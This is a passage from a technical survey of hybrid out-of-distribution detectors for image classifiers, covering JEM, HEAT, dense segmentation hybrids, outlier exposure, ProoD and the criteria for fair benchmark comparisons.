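| JEM, gradient | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Unlike Glow's density, JEM's ranked house numbers as more novel than everyday objects. But on all four collections of pictures, it detected novel images less well than JEM's own confidence did. It beat confidence only on uniform noise, which an ordinary classifier already detected at 0.97, so here the density mainly makes up for a weakness that joint training introduced. Grathwohl and colleagues tested each score separately, so their results don't show whether adding density to confidence would beat confidence alone.

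### A replication and the successors

Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained JEM on CIFAR-10. Two runs with the original sampler reached accuracies of 92.9% and 92.5%, close to the published figure. At the reported checkpoints, their energy scores had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61 on SVHN, compared with 0.67 in the original.

The score also varied greatly during training. In one run, AUROC fell from 0.558 after 65 passes through the data to 0.418 after 85, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. In the other run, it was as low as 0.338 after 45 passes. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that the model again scored house numbers as more familiar than the training images. Two runs are too few to estimate the typical result, but they show that a single published AUROC for JEM's density is not reliable.

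All four of Knopov's runs diverged after 115 to 132 passes, although they used the 40 sampling steps that had stabilised the original. In the runs where the log recorded the collapse, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one pass. Two of the four runs used a different sampler, which did not detectably improve AUROC.

Later work has mostly pursued better images and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. Knopov describes a successor called DAT that replaces the random sampler with a bounded, deterministic search and generates much more realistic images. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add adversarial examples to the joint training. They search for small changes to an image that raise its energy, then train the network to bring the energy back down. The average energy difference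 between an image and its altered copy was 5.9 for JEM and 0.9 for the new model, and accuracy under one standard attack rose from 7% to 66%. The smaller difference should make the energy score worse at flagging altered images, so the method suits operators who want these images labeled correctly but not those who want to be warned about them.

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested models like JEM almost exclusively on images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses JEM to study the balance between the classification and density terms, with human perception as the benchmark. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) compares two kinds of novelty score, the energy from an energy-based image generator and the prediction errors of diffusion and related models. It argues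 that the energy's advantage does not come just from the pretrained vision model that guided the generator's training. The generator is not a classifier, so the comparison covers only density scores.

### HEAT: a Gaussian model with a learned correction

Sampling is easier in the space of a classifier's features, which has far fewer dimensions than an image. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector there called HEAT. It leaves the classifier unchanged and starts from class Gaussians like those behind the Mahalanobis score. For features h, the Gaussian model has the energy

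E_G(h) = −log Σ_c exp(−½ M_c(h)),

where M_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. A small neural network then learns a correction E_θ(h), and the corrected energy is E_G(h) + E_θ(h).

Training lowers the correction on real features and raises it on features sampled from the corrected model. Each sampling run starts from the Gaussians. Another loss term, λE_θ(h)², keeps the correction small. If λ is too low, the correction overwhelms the Gaussian model and training can fail. If it is too high, the detector behaves like the Gaussian model alone. On CIFAR-10, λ values between 2 and 50 gave better results than the Gaussian model alone.

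HEAT corrects two other scores in the same way, the classifier's energy and the score from a second Gaussian model. This model is fitted to each feature's standard deviation across positions in the image, instead of the usual average. The final score is the mean of the three corrected energies, though a more general formula can favour the lowest or highest energy. Lafon and colleagues used the mean for their main results even though favouring lower energies did better on the test data.

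Their ablation measures each part. The figures are averages over six novel collections.

| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier energy | 0.918 | 32.6% | 0.790 | 74.3% |
| Classifier energy, corrected | 0.925 | 31.0% | 0.796 | 72.6% |
| Gaussian | 0.933 | 35.1% | 0.813 | 66.2% |
| Gaussian, corrected | 0.938 | 31.5% | 0.821 | 64.9% |
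| Second Gaussian | 0.927 | 32.7% | 0.796 | 70.0% |
| Second Gaussian, corrected | 0.932 | 30.7% | 0.806 | 68.5% |
| Corrected Gaussian and classifier energy | 0.941 | 28.0% | 0.824 | 65.5% |
| Both corrected Gaussians | 0.946 | 25.6% | 0.827 | 64.3% |
| All three corrected scores | 0.948 | 23.5% | 0.830 | 63.9% |

The correction raised every average AUROC by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Combining scores also helped. The two Gaussian models together reached 0.946 and 0.827, and adding the classifier's energy raised these AUROCs by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Much of HEAT's gain on these data sets therefore came from combining the two feature densities.

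The Gaussian starting point mattered too. Without it, a learned energy matched the plain Gaussian model's AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-10 but scored lower on CIFAR-100, with 0.795 compared to 0.813. When Lafon and colleagues used only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, the learned energy's AUROC fell by 12 points and the Gaussian model's fell by 0.3.

HEAT's components were chosen on the view that Gaussians detect far novelty well and the classifier's energy detects near novelty well. The results only partly support this view. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the Gaussian model had the higher AUROC (0.890 against 0.869), but the classifier's energy had the lower FPR95. With the datasets swapped, the full HEAT score had an AUROC of 0.758, below both the classifier's energy (0.769) and its maximum softmax probability (0.766).

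HEAT gained more on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, its average AUROC over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures was about 0.926, against 0.880 for a Gaussian detector and 0.870 for the classifier's energy. It beat both on the first three datasets and nearly matched the Gaussian detector on Textures. HEAT also has the learned corrections and the second Gaussian model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a classifier signal to a density.

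### Dense hybrids for street scenes

*Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) trains its detector on examples of outliers, whereas HEAT uses no novel inputs in training. The detector is built for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. It needs a novelty score for each pixel because a self-driving car may drive into lost cargo if the network labels it as road.

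Their network has a small extra output that estimates P(outlier | x), the probability that a pixel belongs to pasted-in outlier data. With p̂(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k), the density before division by Z, the novelty score is

log P(outlier | x) − log p̂(x).

The second part, −log p̂(x), is the energy score, so the detector adds it to the log of the outlier probability. Some hypothetical pixels show how each part can correct the other's errors.

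| Pixel from | Status | P(outlier) | log P(outlier) | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | known | 0.01 | −4.6 | −10 | −14.6 |
| Road in deep shadow | known | 0.20 | −1.6 | −9 | −10.6 |
| Unusual bus | known | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4 | −8.6 |
| Lost crate | novel | 0.90 | −0.1 | −5 | −5.1 |
| Sheep | novel | 0.05 | −3.0 | −2 | −5.0 |

The outlier probability alone ranks the shadow as more novel than the sheep, perhaps because the training outliers included nothing like a sheep. The energy alone ranks the bus as more novel than the crate. The sum ranks both novel objects above everything known.

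A perfect estimate of P(outlier | x) would rank pixels by the ratio of their density under the training outliers to their density under the known pixels. Adding the energy can therefore help only if the estimate is inaccurate or the novel objects differ from the training outliers.

### A density loss without sampling

Sampling full street scenes during training would be far too slow. Grcić and Šegvić therefore raise the density of known pixels and lower the density of outlier pixels:

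−log p(x_known) + log p(x_outlier).

Each term contains log Z, with opposite signs, so the unknown constant cancels. They also replace −log p̂(x) for a known pixel with −f_y, the negative logit of its correct class. This can only make the loss larger, because p̂(x) is at least exp(f_y), and the classification loss already contains the same term. What remains is a loss for each kind of pixel, apart from adjustable weights:

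- known pixel with label y: −log p(y|x) − log P(known | x)
- outlier pixel: −log P(outlier | x) + log p̂(x)

The cancellation saves computation but also removes a safeguard. JEM draws samples where its density is high, so training can find and lower false peaks. Here, training lowers the density only on the outliers the designers supply, and the density elsewhere depends on how the network generalises. The result is closer to a second outlier detector than to an estimate of how common each kind of pixel is.

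Grcić and Šegvić make training images by pasting outlier patches into ordinary street scenes. The patches are either real, taken from a general collection of labelled photographs called ADE20K, or generated by a normalising flow while the segmentation network trains. The flow learns to imitate crops of the street scenes, and a second loss term steers it towards patches on which the segmentation network is uncertain. The generated patches show no recognisable objects. Grcić and Šegvić also tried mixing the two kinds, using a real patch with probability b and a generated one otherwise. Detection was best with b = 1, when all the patches were real.

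### Each component against both

The main component test uses two validation sets from the Fishyscapes benchmark. LostAndFound contains photographs of real objects left on roads, and Static contains street scenes with objects pasted in. The table reports average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are novel, averaged over thresholds. Unlike AUROC, AP depends on how rare novel pixels are, and random guessing gets an AP close to zero when they are very rare. FPR95 is the share of known pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones.

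| Training outliers | Score | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Outlier probability | 46.5% | 38.3% | 53.5% | 30.9% |
| Real | Energy | 58.2% | 7.3% | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Real | Both | 60.5% | 6.0% | 63.1% | 4.2% |
| Generated | Outlier probability | 30.1% | 35.0% | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Generated | Energy | 58.1% | 9.0% | 44.6% | 9.5% |
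| Generated | Both | 60.2% | 7.9% | 52.1% | 7.7% |

The combination was best on every measure, with AP 2.1 to 5.1 points above that of the better component. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the energy. Grcić and Šegvić also replaced the energy with the density of a flow fitted to the features. The flow's AP was 61.7% on Static but only 5.7% on LostAndFound, which they attribute to its coarse feature grid. Adding the outlier probability raised the LostAndFound AP only to 6.5%.

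The combination also scored highest on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, with 20 known classes. The measure was open-mIoU, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions of each known class, with both missed novel pixels and false alarms counted as errors. In one test, the energy scored 35.8%, the outlier probability 36.3% and the combination 41.0%. In a second test, with different training photographs, they scored 15.2%, 12.0% and 16.3%.

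Grcić and Šegvić also derived when an equal-weight average has a lower squared error than its better component. If the two components' errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the weaker component's squared error must be less than three times the stronger one's. Positive correlation between the errors makes the condition stricter. On the two COCO tests, the errors had correlations of 0.59 and 0.56. The condition held narrowly, and averaging reduced squared error by roughly 5% and 4%. By comparison, the maximum logit and the energy score had a correlation of 0.98, so combining them would help little.

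These comparisons of a hybrid with its components are fair because all three scores come from one network and the formula weights the two parts equally. But the classifier signal is a trained outlier probability, not confidence about the known classes. The experiments therefore support adding energy to an outlier classifier, but they do not test the more common combination of confidence with density.

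### A generator that supplies outliers but no score

The flow that produces the pasted patches plays no part in the final score. An earlier method also used a generative model only to produce outliers for training. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples* (2017), Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained the generator to produce images at the edge of the training data, and the classifier to give every class the same probability on those images. At test time, the detector uses only the classifier's confidence. Its results can therefore show that training on generated outliers improves the confidence score, but not that adding a density score helps.

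In 2019, Vernekar and colleagues objected in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that the generated images don't cover the whole boundary of the training data, and in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the classifier can still be arbitrarily confident far from that data.

The snout classifier illustrates the second objection. Typical dogs have a snout length of 3, where the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 2. Suppose training adds generated outliers at length 5, where the classifier must be undecided. A ReLU network can do this if the difference falls by 1 per unit of length, from 2 at length 3 to 0 at length 5. If the line continues, the difference is −5 at length 10, so the classifier is still overconfident beyond the outliers, now labeling the animal "cat" with a confidence of 0.993.

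Vernekar and colleagues recommend an explicit "reject" class for the outliers. High confidence far from the data is then harmless if it goes to the reject class, but whether it does depends on how the network extrapolates in each direction.

### Must the outliers resemble the novel inputs?

If outlier training worked only on novel inputs like those it used, an operator would have to know in advance what to expect. Li and colleagues tested this with outlier exposure, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. It trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of real outliers, with the loss

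(classification loss on known images) + α × (cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's probabilities on outliers).

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, using images from 597 other classes as outliers, and tested it on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look least like photographs of objects. The datasets that improved must have included at least some of SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes), so the benefit extended beyond close copies of the training outliers.

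A smaller experiment with a reject class found a narrower benefit. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The test was severe because it used only two known classes and two kinds of outlier. A classifier trained with a broad collection of outliers should miss fewer kinds of novel input.

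Grcić and Šegvić kept the same kind of hybrid detector and varied the source of the outliers. The table gives AP on validation images from Fishyscapes and from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a second benchmark with one track for large anomalies and one for small obstacles on the road.

| Training outliers | LostAndFound | Static | Large anomalies | Small obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 56.9% | 37.4% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
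| GAN, trained jointly | 60.9% | 38.8% | 72.8% | 44.9% |
| Flow, trained jointly | 60.2% | 46.0% | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| ADE20K, crops | 62.1% | 47.7% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| ADE20K, cut-out objects | 63.7% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion | 70.4% | 57.9% | 76.8% | 49.3% |

On LostAndFound, even training with noise came within 7 points of training with cut-out objects. On Static, training with cut-out objects did 21 points better than training with crops from the same photographs, probably because it imitates how the test images were made: Static consists of street scenes with pasted objects. The flow also did better than the GAN on three of the four sets, especially on small obstacles, which is consistent with the objection that a GAN covers too little of the boundary.

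In validation, outliers generated by the flow and real objects gave almost the same results on large anomalies, but on the benchmark's test images AP was 51.5% with generated outliers and 78.0% with real ones. Generated outliers did better in the second COCO test, where open-mIoU was 16.3% with them and 14.7% with ADE20K. Grcić and Šegvić suggest that ADE20K may be a poor match for that task. They also warn that real outliers may overlap with the test anomalies and make a detector look better than it is.

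Pre-training can produce the same overlap unintentionally. Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers, and the best were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet. Yang and colleagues drew ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, so these classifiers had already been trained on images of the supposedly novel classes. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher than that of other classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

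Outlier exposure can also lower a classifier's accuracy on the known classes. It did so in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and under covariate shift the loss was more than 10%. The shifted images included blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the test set, as well as pictures of the same classes from other collections. For an operator who wants correct labels for a dog in a raincoat, outlier exposure would improve detection of foxes but cause more mistakes on dogs.

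## Lowering class confidence where density is low

A separate novelty score does not help a program that reads only the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier labels an aeroplane "cat" with a probability of 0.98, the program acts on that probability, whatever the novelty score. Some hybrids therefore make the class probabilities nearly equal when an input looks novel. Outlier exposure has the same aim but relies on one network to generalise beyond its training outliers, whereas these hybrids add a second model that can override the classifier's output.

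### The mixture formula

Every input is either in-distribution or novel, so the probability of label y has two parts:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, in) P(in | x) + P(y | x, novel) P(novel | x).

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, use the classifier's softmax probability p_y for P(y | x, in). A novel input gives no reason to prefer one known label over another, so they set P(y | x, novel) to 1/K for each of the K classes. With q for P(in | x), the result is

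corrected p_y = q p_y + (1 − q)/K.

Suppose a classifier that distinguishes ten kinds of animal labels an aeroplane as one of them with 98% confidence. If the aeroplane has a 1% chance of being in-distribution, the corrected confidence is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.99/10, or about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess.

| Photograph | Classifier confidence | q | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
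| Sharp cat | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Blurred cat | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Aeroplane, correctly judged improbable | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Aeroplane, wrongly judged familiar | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The correction multiplies every p_y by the same q and adds the same constant, so it never changes which class comes first. Meinke and Hein find q as Smyth did, by applying Bayes' rule to a density for in-distribution inputs and a density for novel ones. Smyth moved the lost probability to an "unknown" class, whereas this formula spreads it over the known classes. The output therefore works with any software that expects K probabilities, but a corrected confidence of 0.40 may come from either a blurred picture of a cat or a clear picture of something that is probably novel.

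The formula can agree with the optimal rejection rule, even though it multiplies the two signals and the optimal rule adds them. If accepting a novel input carries the same penalty as a wrong label, and every rejection carries the same penalty regardless of the input, the expected loss from accepting x is proportional to 1 − q max p_k. The best rule then accepts x when q max p_k is above a threshold. This quantity is the corrected confidence without the small term (1 − q)/K. The result holds only if q and the class probabilities are accurate.

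### Far from the data and close to it

Meinke and Hein model each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixel values. A flow would be a more powerful model, but they had no direct way to control its density far from the training data. They fit the density for novel inputs to 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection, and train the classifier and both mixtures together.

Their proof requires every Gaussian in the novel mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the in-distribution mixture. A wider Gaussian falls off more slowly, so far enough away the novel density exceeds the in-distribution density by any factor. If both sources are equally common, the corrected confidence is at most

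(1/K) (1 + (K − 1) p(x | in) / p(x | novel)),

however certain the classifier is. The bound approaches 1/K as the ratio approaches zero, which removes the runaway confidence of ReLU networks.

Suppose inputs are one-dimensional and both densities are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for in-distribution inputs and 2 for novel ones. If there are ten classes and the classifier is always completely certain, the corrected confidence is 0.70 at x = 0, 0.16 at x = 3 and 0.1002 at x = 5.

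The same two Gaussians offer much less protection in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. In-distribution points then lie about 55 units from the centre, and the two densities become equal only at about 75 units. A novel image much closer to the centre than 75 units gets a q of almost exactly 1, so the correction doesn't fix the classifier's mistake. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) acknowledge that, for real images, Gaussian mixtures are too simple to give guarantees close to the data.

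Between these extremes, Meinke and Hein can certify that confidence stays low throughout a region around a chosen input. They assume the worst case, in which an image in the region lies closer to every in-distribution Gaussian and farther from every novel one than the chosen input does, by the region's full radius. If the confidence bound is still low in that case, no image in the region can have confidence above it.

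They certified regions around 200 images of random noise, then searched each region for the image that a detector scored as most familiar. For outlier exposure and the Mahalanobis distance, every region contained an image that scored as more familiar than the median genuine image, on all five data sets. Their own method had no such failures. For ten classes, they certified that confidence in these regions was at most 11%, but 5.3% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images also fell below that limit.

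The density model helped little with ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.988 and 0.953 for outlier exposure, which used the same outliers but no density model. The density model helped most clearly on smoothed noise with CIFAR-100 as the training data, where AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.946.

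*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) describes a related design that needs no outliers. The design uses a single flow density to adjust each prediction and guarantees high uncertainty far from the training data.

### Imitating a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training examples, and its uncertainty grows away from them. With n training examples it has to invert an n × n matrix, which is impractical for large image collections. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, imitate its behaviour with a classifier and a normalising flow:

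GPify(x) = (MSP − 1/K) Pr(x) + 1/K.

This is the mixture formula for the most probable class, with Pr(x) in place of q. The flow models the classifier's features, and Pr(x) is the share of reference inputs whose density is no higher than that of x. The reference inputs are either the flow's training data or samples from the flow, so GPify doesn't need outliers or a density for novel inputs.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues interpret the result as the probability that the image is valid and the label correct. This interpretation is doubtful because Pr(x) is a p-value, not the probability that the image is in-distribution. If the flow is accurate, Pr(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for in-distribution images. A cat image of median density therefore gets 0.5, which lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.54 with ten classes. The resulting score may still rank inputs well.

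They tested it on 150 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, treating 100 as known and 50 as novel. The flow worked best when fitted to images that the classifier had not trained on, so they used 4,000 validation images to fit it and kept 1,000 for testing. The table shows the AUROC for separating known from novel images. SIRC is the earlier formula in which a feature score affects the result only when that score is unusual, and here it uses the same flow. The GPify column uses samples from the flow, and they tuned the spread of those samples without novel data.

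| Classifier | MSP | Flow | SIRC with flow | GPify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.939 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.725 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Swin-B | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.833 |

GPify beat the better of its two components by 11 points with ResNet34 and by 1.4 with Swin-B, but did slightly worse than that component with the other two classifiers. The ResNet34 result needs replication. When the reference inputs were the flow's training data, ResNet34 and the same flow reached only 0.839, so most of the gain came from how GPify converted densities to ranks.

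GPify also separated correct from incorrect labels about as well as the better component, with differences between −0.4 and +0.8 points. It is therefore useful to an operator who wants one score for both tasks, even where it does not improve novelty detection.

### Deliberate attack

To make a detector accept a novel image, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the novelty score, change the pixels slightly to lower the score, and repeat. Limiting the change to each pixel keeps the image looking the same to people. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) also considers the reverse attack, which causes a false alarm by making a familiar image look novel.

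A second signal can help detect adversarial images if the attacker ignores it. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues altered known images until the classifier chose a wrong label with more than 99% confidence, without taking the flow into account. GPify separated altered from genuine images with an AUROC of 0.988 for ResNet34, 0.926 for Swin-B and 0.804 for ViT-B16. For EfficientNet-B0 the AUROC was 0.019, so GPify rated nearly all the altered images as more familiar than genuine ones.

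Both signals usually come from the same network, so an attack on one can also change the other. *HALO* (2025) reports that an attack designed for softmax scores also greatly reduced the AUROC of a relative Mahalanobis distance.

An attacker who knows about both signals can search for inputs that fool both. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this with an unusual attack that changes a CIFAR-10 image heavily while the classifier stays nearly certain of the original, correct label. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the clean images to about 8% on the most heavily changed ones. The changed images are therefore unlike the training data, although they began as genuine examples.

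At a false-alarm rate of 5%, MSP and energy flagged none of these images, while the Mahalanobis distance of a ResNet-18's features flagged all of them. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's objective with various weights.

| Weight on the Mahalanobis distance | Images that keep their label | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
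| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |

A hybrid that flags an image when either signal fires would have caught every image from the first attack and none from the second. The attacker did not need the detector's exact parameters, since a Mahalanobis detector fitted to separate data also failed. The original advantage also depended on the network. With a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50% of the images from an attacker who ignored it.

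Three signals did no better in *TriScore* (2026), which combines energy with two tests of how stable a prediction is. At a 5% false-alarm rate on the network Swin-T, an attack on the classifier alone caused 16% of images to be both mislabelled by the classifier and missed by the detector. An attack on both classifier and detector raised this to 99%. Across four networks, the best informed attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. None of the three signals is generative, so the result concerns extra signals in general. It agrees with Borji's finding that a second signal offers little protection if the attacker can lower it as easily as the first.

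Stoica and colleagues try to make the signal harder for an attacker to change. Their detector adds random noise to many copies of an input, scores each copy and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. They report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. More noise makes the detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Stoica and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to computing the score without gradients, but an attacker can still estimate gradients by averaging over many random draws.

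*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used such an attack against its own randomised defence. On one set of images, AUROC fell from 0.977 without attack to 0.762 under a standard attack and 0.671 under the informed one. Meinke and colleagues had earlier found much larger drops when they retested ATOM and ACET, two detectors reported to be almost perfectly robust. Under stronger attacks with smaller permitted changes, the AUROC of both published CIFAR-100 models on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.002.

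### A certified hybrid

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, whereas a certificate covers every change up to a stated size. Meinke and colleagues obtain a certificate with ProoD, a hybrid that uses the mixture formula but estimates q with a small second network, the discriminator. They train it to separate in-distribution images from outliers, so it estimates a density ratio without modeling either density.

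Since no classifier probability can exceed 1, the corrected confidence is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (largest q within the permitted change).

The certificate therefore needs a bound only on the discriminator, so the classifier can be any network. To find the bound, Meinke and colleagues pass a range of values through the discriminator instead of a single image. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.19 and 0.21, its output must lie between 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating this at every layer gives an upper bound on q. The ranges become too wide in deep networks, so the discriminator has only five layers.

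The permitted change is 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Training lowers the highest possible q within this range of each outlier. The discriminator's output layer has only negative weights, so q approaches zero far from the data in almost every direction.

Lowering q too readily would harm ordinary detection, so the method adds a constant to the discriminator's output before the classifier is trained. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by about 20. If the highest possible q around a novel image is 0.30, the corrected confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.37. The shift raises that q to 0.90 and the limit to 0.91.

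The table compares ProoD with its two components. "Guaranteed" is the lowest AUROC that any attack within the limit could cause. Outlier exposure has no guarantee, so its second column shows the AUROC under the attacks tested. The last row uses nine types of animal from ImageNet as the known classes.

| In-distribution / novel | Outlier exposure, no attack | Outlier exposure, attacked | Discriminator, no attack | Discriminator, guaranteed | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed |
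|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0.610 | 0.582 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Animals / flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.768 | 0.969 | 0.575 |

ProoD detects unaltered novel images about as well as outlier exposure and keeps part of the discriminator's guarantee. Here the second signal does make an informed attack harder, because the discriminator is robust by itself and the formula lets it overrule a confident classifier. The guarantee is still modest, with an AUROC of 0.461, so in the worst case an altered novel image is scored as more familiar than a random image from the known classes more than half the time.

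ProoD hardly changes accuracy on the known classes, which is 95.0% on CIFAR-10 against 94.9% for outlier exposure. The discriminator adds less than a third to the classifier's memory use, but for CIFAR it takes about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, against just over 4 for the classifier. ProoD also needs suitable outliers and does not protect against attacks that make genuine images look novel. Its guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 falls from 0.461 to 0.392 when the changes to the image are about three times as large.

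When an operator sets ProoD's threshold to accept 95% of genuine images, ProoD can guarantee almost nothing about how many altered novel images it will reject. In Meinke and colleagues' main tests, attacks got at least 98.7% of altered novel images accepted on every pair of datasets. The discriminator alone guarantees that at most 65% of altered flowers pass as animals, but it accepts 59% of unaltered flowers, compared with 18.5% for ProoD.

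## Whether hybrids beat their components

ProoD's guarantee against attacks can justify its second network even if that network does not improve detection when there is no attack. A hybrid without such a guarantee has to detect novel inputs better than the stronger of its two components, because otherwise an operator could drop the weaker one without making detection worse.

### What a fair test needs

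Suppose a classifier's confidence separates foxes from cats and dogs with an AUROC of 0.85, and a new hybrid reaches 0.90. The density model may deserve the credit, but so may a better classifier, a lucky choice of weights or an unusual set of foxes. A fair comparison needs five things to rule these out:

- The hybrid and its components use the same trained network.
- The researchers report each component alone. If the density score reaches 0.92 by itself, adding confidence did harm.
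- Nobody tunes the hybrid on the novel inputs in the test.
- The test includes both near and far novelty, because a formula that suits textures may fail on foxes.
- An ensemble of two ordinary classifiers serves as a control.

Comparing the hybrid with an ensemble of classifiers matters most when the hybrid has a separate generative network. Averaging two noisy scores reduces the noise whatever the scores measure, so if adding a second cat-and-dog classifier raises AUROC to 0.90, as the hybrid does, modelling density gave no extra benefit. Vaze, Han and colleagues report in *Open-Set Recognition* that an ensemble improved the detection of new classes in TinyImageNet even after they had improved the classifier's training.

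Li and colleagues doubt that ensembles measure novelty. An ensemble's members disagree where the training data leave several classifiers equally plausible, so they disagree less as the data grow. If they were trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, they would all agree, yet foxes would still be novel. In a small test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, Li and colleagues approximated an ensemble by letting the weights of the last layer vary. Detection got worse as they added training data, until it was close to that of a single classifier. A hybrid may therefore beat an ensemble more easily when training data are plentiful.

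The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark enforces several of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues use different novel images for training, tuning and testing, and separate near from far novelty. They also train each network three times, except on the full ImageNet. The near-novelty AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, so beating it by a point or two in one run is weak evidence of a better detector. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, which made the task ordinary classification. The new version still has a weakness, because its tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test collections.

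The novel collections can also contain images of known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a check by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, who found such overlap in 20% of Textures, almost 60% of Places and over 40% of the ImageNet-21K splits that SSB-Hard comes from. If 40% of the "novel" images show known classes and look like ordinary examples of them, even a perfect detector ranks those images no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

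### Hybrid-Add and ViM

Li and colleagues tested whether feature scores and logit scores fail on different inputs by comparing Hybrid-Add, their sum of normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, with each component on the same networks. Hybrid-Add outperformed both components on Textures for some networks, which shows that the two scores sometimes correct each other's errors, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

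ViM was also inconsistent. It improved many networks' results on Textures but did not reliably beat MSP and the Mahalanobis score across the three collections. On ImageNet-OOD, it beat the Mahalanobis score with ResNets, but with vision transformers it gave little improvement or worse results.

These results are evidence against the general claim that hybrids are better, but they do not show that every combination fails. Hybrid-Add is one formula with equal weights, and the earlier example of correlated scores shows why such a sum may gain little when both scores come from the same features. The ViM comparison also leaves out one of ViM's components. ViM adds the residual to the energy score, so it could beat both and still lose to MSP.

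OpenOOD v1.5 includes the energy score. The table gives AUROC for four training datasets. ImageNet-200, one of the four, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

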